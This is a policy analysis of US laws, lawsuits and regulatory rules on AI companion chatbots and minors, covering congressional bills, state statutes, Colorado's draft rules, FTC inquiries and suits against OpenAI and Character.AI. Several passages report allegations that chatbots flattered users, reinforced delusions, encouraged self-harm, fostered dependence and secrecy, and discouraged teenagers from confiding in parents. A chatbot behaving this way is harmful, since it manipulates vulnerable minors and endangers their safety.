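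Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsors the Senate version, will support only a bill that includes the duty of care. "The Senate cannot and will not accept the version that the House passed," she said, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that the House bill would help companies get existing lawsuits dismissed. Pallone replied that he and Guthrie wrote the state-law clause to let those suits continue.

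The text supports Pallone, since it expressly preserves tort and product-liability law. But Cantwell's concern has some basis, because a company that had followed the federal rules would surely cite its compliance to a jury as evidence that it had behaved reasonably.

The Senate bill has 76 co-sponsors, and an earlier version passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 before stalling in the House. According to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal tried to pass the current bill by unanimous consent just before the pre-election recess, but Rand Paul objected, and a single objection is enough to stop that procedure. The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote if its leaders gave the bill floor time. Congress could also pass the chatbot rules separately, which would avoid the argument over social media.

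### Civil-liberties objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects most to the words "should have known". Its analyst Joe Mullin says that a company afraid of liability will have to sort teenagers from adults, and that most companies will not simply trust what users enter. Instead, he says, they would use driver's licences, face scans or software that analyses behaviour. McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, criticises the whole package as an attempt to control Americans' browsing and private messages. FIRE, the free-speech group, argues that government should pursue people who misuse a service rather than regulate the service's design.

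The House sponsors anticipated part of this. Their bill specifies that it does not require a company to collect age information it does not already collect, and it forbids enforcement based on the viewpoint of protected speech. The first clause helps a company that has no evidence of a user's age, but it helps much less when the user has been discussing tenth grade, because the company already holds that evidence. Some companies would therefore check ages to be safe, so the EFF's prediction is reasonable even though the bill does not require checks.

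Parental control raises a different problem. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". Ted Cruz sponsors it with the Democrat Brian Schatz. He defended the committee's package by saying almost all parents struggle with letting children use and benefit from new technology (LaCasse, *US Senate committee approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*). Both arguments have merit. Many parents want better tools, but a teenager hiding depression from a hostile parent could lose the one place where she talks about it.

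NetChoice, a tech industry trade group, prefers the House bill to the Senate's but considers both unconstitutional, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). If the KIDS Act became law, challengers would have to bring constitutional claims in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., so they could not choose a friendlier circuit.

### Bills about AI in general

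Congress could also override chatbot laws through a bill on another subject. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would suspend some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The suspension would cover state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

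By September, Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters account based on unnamed sources. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases. Reuters also called this requirement a duty of care, but it is unrelated to the one in KOSA. The senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether the bill would override state rules about chatbots that pose as a child's romantic partner.

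### What would happen to New York's law

New York's S 9051 bars twelve features from chatbots for minors and requires age checks. It is a useful test because it goes furthest beyond what Congress is likely to pass.

| Federal action | Likely effect on S 9051 |
| --- | --- |
| A floor, as in the KIDS Act | Survives almost entirely |
| A ceiling on chatbot rules for minors | New York could enforce nothing stricter than the federal rules |
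| A three-year pause on state laws about AI development | Probably survives, though companies would dispute it |
| An override of all state AI laws, with no child-safety exception | Falls completely |
| A lawsuit by the federal task force | Stays in force unless a judge blocks it |
| Conditions on federal grants | Stays law, but the state might agree not to enforce it |

Under the KIDS Act, a company challenging state law would have its best chance against the ban on using health information from earlier conversations. It could argue that the ban falls outside the clause for "greater protection" because a chatbot that must disregard a child's earlier mention of self-harm protects that child less. But the company would still have to show that the ban conflicts with the federal act, which has no rule on memory. New York's age checks should also survive, because the federal clause on collecting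 ages limits only what the KIDS Act itself requires.

A pause on laws about AI development would cause more argument. New York would argue that its law regulates what a company offers to minors, whoever built the model. A company would respond that the law forbids "design features" and that removing flattery may mean retraining the model. If Congress enacted such a pause in 2027 and a court agreed with the company, New York could not enforce the law again until 2030.

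The task force would probably challenge the limits on what a chatbot can say. New York probably forbids a tutoring chatbot from saying "You seem frustrated" unprompted, even if the remark is true. Federal lawyers could argue that this makes an AI alter truthful outputs. New York would answer that leaving a remark out deceives nobody, which seems the better argument under a federal law against deception. The First Amendment is a more serious threat to this part of New York's law.

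### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Before then, supporters of the House and Senate bills could still try to combine them. Representative Erin Houchin, who introduced the SAFE BOTs Act, also hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any final package. If the KIDS Act and the Senate's bills have not become law when the old Congress ends on 3 January, they expire and members would have to reintroduce them.

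Pallone and Cantwell are in line to lead the two committees that handle most of this legislation. They disagreed about the KIDS Act, but both want states to remain free to pass stricter laws, so a federal ceiling on chatbot rules for minors is now less likely. Their views on the duty of care may also be easier to reconcile than those of the House and Senate under Republican control.

Democrats will not be able to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills throughout the forecast period because his term runs until 20 January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, a margin the KIDS Act reached in the House.

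The White House could also bargain for the override of state AI laws that it wants. In June, Blackburn was negotiating with it over a package that combined KOSA with preemption of some of those laws. Trahan's and Klobuchar's drafts show that some Democrats are open to that kind of deal. Democrats could accept a limited override of state laws on AI development in return for federal child-safety rules. Whether state chatbot laws stayed in force would then depend on how the statute worded the exception for them.

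## Enforcement by regulators, attorneys general and families

A chatbot law that survives in Congress and in court still changes little if companies can safely ignore it. By autumn 2026, only the New York, California and Hawaii laws had taken effect. The best-known cases against chatbot companies rely on older law. Attorneys general use bans on unfair and deceptive business practices, and families use the rules on defective products long applied to makers of cars and drugs.

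Older laws are available immediately but are harder to use. An investigator enforcing Washington's chatbot statute would only have to show that the hourly notice to a minor never appeared, but a state using a general consumer-protection law must first persuade a judge that leaving out the notice was deceptive or unfair.

### The FTC's questions

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, 2025). Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion bots affect children's mental health (DLA Piper, *AI companion bots*, 2025).

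According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the FTC asked companies how they make money from engagement, turn a user's message into a reply, and develop and approve characters. It also asked how they test for harm before and after release, what they do to protect children, and what they tell users and parents. The question about engagement may matter most for the new state laws, since some of them ban certain rewards only if the company intends to increase engagement.

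The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, but its staff didn't publish their report until September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

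The agency has since opened a separate investigation that could lead to a case. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it a broad probe into the safety of AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) points out that neither report described the specific conduct under investigation. The investigation may therefore have little to do with children.

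According to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Italy has already used a general privacy law to fine the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly for inadequate age checks.

### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, proposed rules to clarify the state's chatbot law. The law doesn't require him to write any, but he believed they would make companies' duties clearer, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. His office filed a draft on 11 August 2026 and released a revised version on 6 October. The rules, like the law, would take effect on 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), fills several gaps that other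 states have left.

| Subject | August draft |
| --- | --- |
| When the three-hour timer restarts | A temporary pause does not end a conversation, which can also continue across several threads or characters |
| Disclaimers that stay on screen | The text must remain visible without scrolling and be at least as large as any other text on the interface |
| Rewards | The term includes badges, leaderboards, login streaks and extra features that users earn by staying longer |
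| Memory of earlier chats | Off by default for minors, as is the use of their data for training |
| Characters posing as professionals | The attorney general will consider whether the company tries to block names containing words such as "therapist" or "doctor" |

Suppose Leah, the invented 15-year-old, lives in Colorado. If she stops for dinner and returns forty minutes later, the timer keeps running. It is less clear what happens if she returns the next morning, because the draft doesn't define a temporary pause.

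The draft would also help if she had registered as a 22-year-old. A company could not rely solely on the birth date a user types in, or make government ID the only way to prove age. It could not treat her as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive age check. It would have to revise its estimate of her age as evidence accumulated, including "recurring discussion of grade-level and high-school situations". Other states have left open whether a company "knows" what a user has told its chatbot. Colorado would treat the company as knowing anything its software processed, even if no employee had read it.

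The standard for accuracy is weaker. A company's error rates only have to match the industry's, so if all companies failed to identify a third of their teenage users, that rate would be acceptable. Companies would have to report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse, but a company that never rechecked its estimates would have no mistakes to report.

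The draft improves the reporting of crisis referrals in a similar way. Besides the number of referrals, a company would report the number of conversations and the share of referrals that responded to a real risk. Suppose it made 100,000 referrals in 50 million conversations, and 60% were accurate. Regulators would learn that it had found 60,000 genuine cases, but not whether it had missed another 5,000 or 500,000. The draft asks companies to explain how they measure missed cases but doesn't prescribe a method, so their figures may not be comparable. The timetable also needs correcting, because the first report is due on 1 July 2027 but must cover all of 2027.

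The draft turns a vague ban on emotional dependence into something close to a duty to test. The attorney general would ask whether a company had regularly tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors. The tests would cover chatbot behavior such as encouraging secrecy, claiming to be the only one who understands a child, and using guilt or loneliness to keep the child talking. An investigator could then ask for the results instead of arguing about what "dependence" means. Where the law requires "technically feasible" measures against sexual content, the draft treats "choosing not to deploy" the chatbot as one possible safeguard, though few companies will consider it one.

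Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the rules create more work than the statutes suggest. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, or a grace period. Its letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), objects that Attorney General Weiser has only promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which does not bind later decisions. The objection is fair, especially because term limits require Weiser to leave office in January 2027, days after the rules take effect. Privacy and consumer groups, including EPIC, have asked for stronger rules.

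### From letters to lawsuits

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the makers of Replika and Chai, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The attorneys general cited internal documents in which Meta allowed its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The same office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) describes a second letter, sent that December, which demanded better safeguards. Such letters aren't binding, but they make it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about the danger.

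Texas had already gone further. In December 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation of Character.AI and fourteen other companies over children's privacy and safety. In August 2025 he began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. He used civil investigative demands, which let an attorney general obtain a company's records before deciding whether to sue.

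Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under state consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, accusing the company of endangering children. Lawsuits by families had already made many of the same allegations public, which saved the state some work in building its case.

In most states, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. Many states also follow the FTC's test for unfairness, which requires a practice to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the practice's benefits. If a company told parents that its chatbot was safe for 13-year-olds when its own tests showed that it often gave instructions for self-harm, an attorney general could sue for deception without identifying an injured child. If the company dropped the safety claim but changed nothing else, a case based only on deception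 would become much weaker, and the state would have to show that the product itself was unfair to consumers.

### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. The state is seeking changes to the company's conduct, damages, the company's gains from the alleged wrongdoing, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court found one violation for each of 100,000 teenage users, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, although judges often award much less.

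Florida's central claim is that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT while hiding its risks, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes another claim, that the company collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. That claim may be easier to prove than harm to mental health because it depends on what OpenAI knew about users' ages and what data it collected.

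On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, authorities or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

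The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to impose penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models share human values. That demand has little to do with minors, and it could prolong the cases because judges would have to decide whether a consumer-protection law gives them power over research on future models.

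OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that states should make policy for the whole industry instead of one company. Fortune noted that all the allegations might predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. That may help OpenAI, because a later improvement can persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary, though it does not cancel penalties for earlier violations. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and in October Common Sense Media said that some of its protections don't work as intended.

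Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article credited to the technology newsletter Platformer. Trump carried all eight states in 2024, as well as Florida, Kentucky and Texas, whereas Harris carried eight of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws. Lawsuits have therefore put pressure on chatbot companies in many states without a chatbot law. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have both sued and passed chatbot laws, but those laws take effect in July 2027 and so do not cover the conduct alleged in the October complaints.

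States recently used the same kind of claim to win a settlement from Meta. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) presents the OpenAI suits as an extension of that effort. But the Meta litigation, which 42 attorneys general joined in 2023, took nearly three years to settle. On the same schedule, the October suits against OpenAI would end in the summer of 2029.

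OpenAI might settle sooner, since it has seen what Meta paid and would otherwise have to defend itself in nine states at once. A settlement could require notices, age checks or limits on manipulation without a legislative vote. But it would bind only OpenAI, so Character.AI or a small companion app could carry on as before.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Families have to prove more than an attorney general does, because they sue over a particular injury. Many bring a claim of strict liability, which does not depend on whether the company was careless. They usually have to show that:

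- the chatbot is a product
- it had a defective design, or lacked an adequate warning, when it reached the user
- the defect caused the injury
- the law allows compensation for the resulting losses

Juries often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was feasible and worth its cost. A family might argue that the company could have ended a conversation about suicide methods and shown a hotline number. Families often also claim negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care.

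Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because the information in the book was not a product. A chatbot company can make the same argument about what its chatbot writes.

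Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated the company's app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

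That distinction is easy to apply to an age check but harder to apply to a chatbot's reply. If a character tells a boy that it loves him, the company can argue that the sentence expresses an idea. The family can answer that the company designed the software to keep children attached and that the sentence is a result of that design. Most cases about emotional manipulation will involve this dispute.

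Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, so it could still pursue the defence.

Her ruling was preliminary. She was deciding a motion to dismiss, for which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Garcia still had to prove that the design was defective and caused her son's death.

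### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

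Both sets of numbers could be correct, since each side counted something different. The jury would have to decide what would have happened if the product had been safer, which may depend on the defect. If a family complains that the company never alerted the parents, they need to show that an alert would have reached the parents in time and that the parents could probably have saved their child. If the family complains that the chatbot explained a method of suicide, the company will say that the child could have found it with a search engine. The family might answer that the chatbot also spent months discouraging the child from telling anyone, which a search engine would not have done.

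Families also face an older legal obstacle. Many courts have treated suicide as a person's own decision, which breaks the chain of causation between someone else's wrongdoing and the death. Exceptions include cases where a hospital has a duty to protect a suicidal patient or where the defendant's conduct caused the mental state that led to the suicide. Foreseeability may help families more against chatbot companies than against most manufacturers, because a company that flags hundreds of a child's messages can hardly say the danger was unforeseeable.

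Statistics could support a family's case, but only a large effect would be enough without other evidence. In a civil trial, a plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the probability must exceed 50%. Suppose people who use a product suffer an injury at *R* times the rate of otherwise similar people who don't. The share of users' injuries that the product caused is then roughly

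(*R* − 1) / *R*.

If *R* is 1.5, the product caused about a third of the injuries, and if *R* is 3, it caused about two-thirds. The share exceeds half only when *R* is greater than 2. Researchers have not established a value of *R* for chatbots and suicide, and the Jed Foundation's survey doesn't establish one because it shows only a correlation.

The formula gives an average for a group, but a family can offer evidence about one child. Chat logs are unusually good evidence. A lawyer suing a social network may have to reconstruct what a teenager saw in a feed, while a chatbot transcript shows what the child wrote, how the software replied and how the child reacted. The transcript can also hurt the family's case if it shows that the child had a long history of suicidal thoughts or that the chatbot repeatedly advised the child to get help.

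### Settlements and new cases

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms. Mills counts five settled wrongful-death cases, although some of the children had survived. Garcia's case had been due for trial in November 2026.

The settlements spared the families a trial, but as a result no jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to. Companies have good reason to settle the strongest cases against them before a verdict, so the legal questions may stay open even as companies pay more settlements.

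Families have continued to sue OpenAI, which faced seven more suits in California courts in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, including that of a 17-year-old, and the other three involved people who had survived a mental-health crisis. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. British Columbia had also sued the company in September. Many of the private plaintiffs are adults or their relatives, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would also help families of minors.

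A company may also run out of money before it pays. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa's post on a blog about chatbot failures, describes bankruptcy filings in which a bidder offers $10 million for Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits. A state can usually continue a case to protect the public, but it must wait with other creditors to collect any penalty. If Brinsa's account is right, Kentucky could still pursue its case, but families with new claims might recover little.

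### COPPA as a yardstick

The FTC dealt with a similar proposed sale in its first case under COPPA, the 1998 law on children's data. Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell its customer records after promising never to share them. The FTC sued in July 2000 and soon added a claim that the shop had collected children's data without their parents' consent. Toysmart never sold the records, and a Disney subsidiary paid to have them destroyed.

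That case came 21 months after Congress passed COPPA but three months after the FTC's rule took effect. The first fines followed in April 2001. Fines have since become much larger, as some of the best-known cases show.

| Year | Company | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Three website operators together | $100,000 |
| 2019 | Musical.ly, now TikTok | $5.7 million |
| 2019 | Google and YouTube, including New York's share | $170 million |
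| 2022 | Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite | $275 million |
| 2023 | Amazon, over its Alexa voice assistant | $25 million |
| 2025 | Disney | $10 million |

The FTC brought only about 40 cases in COPPA's first 25 years, or about 1.6 a year, while millions of websites and apps operated. A small company could reasonably assume the agency would never notice it. The largest penalties came about two decades after the law was passed, so COPPA's history suggests that a first case can come quickly but heavy penalties may take much longer.

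If all the state chatbot laws together produced cases at COPPA's rate, there would be about three in 2027 and 2028. The actual number could be higher, because a dozen attorneys general can act independently and chatbots are attracting far more attention than children's websites did in 2000. But few states have as many privacy lawyers as the FTC, and some attorneys general may prefer to join a large coalition against OpenAI than bring a small case about missing notices.

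### When individuals can sue

The FTC and state attorneys general can sue under COPPA, but families can't. The FTC brought roughly 40 COPPA cases in 25 years, while OpenAI alone was facing dozens of private suits about fourteen months after the Raines filed theirs. The comparison is imperfect because a family that has lost a child can seek large damages, whereas few people would hire a lawyer over a website's consent form.

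Two state laws on biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, are a better comparison. Illinois passed its law in 2008 and let individuals sue. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general.

| | Illinois | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can sue | Individuals | Attorney general |
| Pace of enforcement | Well over a thousand suits | First suit in 2022, thirteen years after passage |
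| Settlement with Facebook or its parent, Meta | $650 million | $1.4 billion |

Private suits in Illinois reached many ordinary employers that used fingerprint time clocks and that a busy attorney general would probably have left alone. The suits also rewarded lawyers for pursuing technical violations that had harmed nobody, and in 2024 legislators limited the damages. Texas brought few cases but won more money from Meta than the Illinois plaintiffs did. A private right of action therefore seems to matter most for smaller companies, while a determined attorney general can threaten a large one at least as much as private suits can.

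California's two chatbot laws probably won't produce a wave of suits like the one under Illinois's biometric privacy law, because both require an injury. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people could sue under that state's law without showing any injury beyond the violation itself, and many more suits followed.

In most of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws, enforcement depends largely on the attorney general. An earlier version of Colorado's law set the penalty at $1,000 per violation and made the attorney general responsible for enforcement. Penalties for many violations could add up to enough to worry any company, but only if the attorney general considered chatbots a priority.

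Families may still benefit from a law they can't sue under. In many states, a plaintiff can use a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as proof of it. If a company lacked a crisis protocol that the law required, the family would not have to persuade the jury that a careful company would have had one, but they would still have to prove that this failure caused the harm. Arizona's vetoed bill would have barred this use of the statute.

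New York's attorney general helped develop S 9051 and is more likely than most attorneys general to use a chatbot law. The office can also seek much higher penalties under S 9051 than Colorado's attorney general can under Colorado's law.

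## Effects on general-purpose assistants

In Pew's 2025 survey, 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. Rules for companion chatbots will therefore do little for most teenagers unless they also change general-purpose assistants. This can happen if a law covers assistants even though its title mentions only companions, or if a company applies a rule to products and states that the law leaves out.

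### Which assistants the laws cover

Most of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws cover chatbots that can sustain a relationship with the user. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead cover AI services that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not a relationship develops. These four laws may leave out more assistants than the others do, even though their wording looks wider, because of the word "primarily" and some generous exemptions.

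New York's 2025 law has the narrowest definition. *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) covers only systems that a company designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship and that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that discusses a teenager's feelings only after she mentions them probably falls outside the law.

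The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the final text of SB 243, covers chatbots based on their capabilities rather than their makers' intent. It applies to a system that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that this probably includes most general-purpose models, since a user can prompt them to behave like a person.

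Connecticut belongs with California, although two accounts by lawyers at DLA Piper group it with Idaho and Iowa. The act that the governor signed contains neither the wider definition nor the capability test. Tobey and colleagues attribute both to Connecticut's law, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) warned that a law with these provisions might effectively ban chatbots for minors.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers only systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. A company may offer such a system to minors if its measures against the harms listed in the act "meet or exceed industry standards". Getting a chatbot to act as a therapist once would therefore not prove a violation, and companies have much less reason to exclude minors than they would under a rule based on what a chatbot is capable of doing. The weakness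 of this approach is that the industry's own practices set the standard.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* and Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI law* (2026) both read the definition this way. The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that Connecticut limits manipulative engagement techniques and that both Connecticut and Georgia require parental tools. At least nine states therefore limit engagement or manipulation, and at least seven require parental tools.

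### The exemptions

The exemptions matter as much as the definitions. The table compares California and Connecticut with Idaho (*Conversational AI Safety Act*), Iowa (*Senate File 2417*) and Nebraska (LB 525), which use the other wording.

| Product | California | Connecticut | Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer-service bots | Exempt if used for nothing else | Exempt if used for nothing else and not marketed as companions | Exempt |
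| Video-game characters that discuss only the game | Exempt | Exempt | Named as exempt only in Idaho |
| Tools for one narrow topic | No separate exemption | Exempt unless mainly about mental health | Exempt |
| School tools | No separate exemption | Exempt if limited to the curriculum | No separate exemption |
| Voice assistants | Exempt only on stand-alone devices, and only if they form no relationship | Same as California | Exempt on consumer devices generally |
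| Chatbots built into other software | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt if the other software is not itself a chatbot service |

Colorado's list of exemptions is longer. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as amended by the House in April, had eleven, including one for chatbots in theme parks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* added an exemption for chatbots built into other software, but not those designed for emotional companionship or built into social media platforms. The Senate amended the bill again before passing it, so the final exemptions may differ.

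The House had exempted a voice assistant only if it could not "maintain" a dialogue about suicide. The same committee also changed "maintain" to "encourage". Under the House wording, a company could have lost the exemption if its assistant kept talking to a suicidal teenager while telling her where to get help.

Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses, according to Tobey and colleagues.

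### One assistant under six definitions

Suppose a company makes an assistant called Marlow. It remembers earlier conversations and plays characters on request, but it doesn't ask about feelings unless the user brings them up. The company offers Marlow as an app, builds it into a photo-sharing network, and installs it as the voice assistant on its phones. Leah, the invented 15-year-old, could have the same conversation with it in all three places.

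| Law | Marlow's own app | Inside the photo-sharing network | Voice assistant on a phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 2025 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| California SB 243 | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Connecticut | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Probably covered | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
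| Colorado | Probably covered | Covered if the committee's wording survived | Uncertain |
| New York S 9051 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The states whose definition seems wider would probably regulate only one of the three versions. This supports NPR's finding that some of the new laws exempt most popular chatbots. It also helps companies that own other popular products. Meta can offer its assistant inside Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google can put Gemini on Android phones, while OpenAI depends much more on the ChatGPT app.

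Even whether the laws cover Marlow is open to argument. Its maker could say that an assistant primarily answers questions, and cite Pew's finding that far more teenagers use chatbots to search for information than for casual conversation. An attorney general would reply that Marlow simulates human conversation whatever the subject. That reply is stronger in Idaho and Nebraska, where the definition depends on what the software primarily does, than in Iowa, where it depends on the software's "primary purpose".

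Idaho also exempts services open only to people who have a "commercial agreement, enterprise contract, or similar business arrangement" with the company. The legislature probably had business customers in mind, but a companion app without a free version could argue that a paid subscription is a commercial agreement. Nebraska's protections for minors apply only to account holders, so they don't cover minors who use ChatGPT without an account.

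New York's newer law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), closes most of these gaps. It does not require a relationship or a primary purpose, and it does not exempt voice assistants or chatbots built into other software.

### One design or many

A company that must change its assistant in one state has to decide whether to change it elsewhere too. If cost were the only consideration, it would use one version everywhere when

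*F* > *N* × *l*,

where *F* is the yearly cost of running a separate version for the strict states, *N* is the number of users elsewhere whose product would change, and *l* is the average yearly loss per user from the change. The loss includes revenue and, if the company cares about it, usefulness.

Suppose Marlow has ten million teenage users in the United States, two million of them in states with strict rules, and a separate version for those states costs $4 million a year. The company would then apply a rule nationwide if doing so cost less than 50 cents a year for each of the other eight million teenagers.

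| Rule | Yearly loss per teenager | Loss from applying it nationwide | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly reminder that Marlow is an AI | $0.05 | $400,000 | One version |
| No guilt-tripping when a user leaves | $0.25 | $2 million | One version |
| Two-hour daily limit | $3 | $24 million | Separate versions |

The break-even point rises as more states adopt a rule. If strict states had six million of the teenagers, Marlow would accept a loss of up to $1 for each of the remaining four million. But it would not extend a daily limit that cost $3 per teenager beyond the strict states until those states had about 87% of its teenage users. Under these figures, mild rules spread to other states after a few states act, while expensive ones spread only after the strict states have most of the country's teenage users.

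New York's age checks are different because they affect adults. If Marlow had 100 million adult users outside New York and each check cost 20 cents, applying the checks nationwide would cost $20 million before counting any teenagers. The company would probably build a separate version for New York, which S 9051 makes possible because it doesn't apply when a user is physically outside the state. Marlow would still have to locate its users, and a New York teenager could get a warmer chatbot by leaving the state or using a VPN.

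A company that maintains separate versions has to write extra code and test each new model against each set of rules, and it may pay penalties when it puts a user in the wrong group. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state rules would complicate compliance without meaningfully protecting children. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that Connecticut's hourly reminder for minors could become the practical default if companies comply uniformly. One would expect the same from the example, since the change is inexpensive.

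Lawsuits give companies another reason to use one version. Suppose a boy in Ohio dies after Marlow spent months urging him to stay in conversations, even though the company had removed that behavior in Washington. His family would not have to argue that a safer design was feasible, since the company was already selling one. A lawyer for the company might therefore recommend the safer version everywhere, even where the formula favors two versions.

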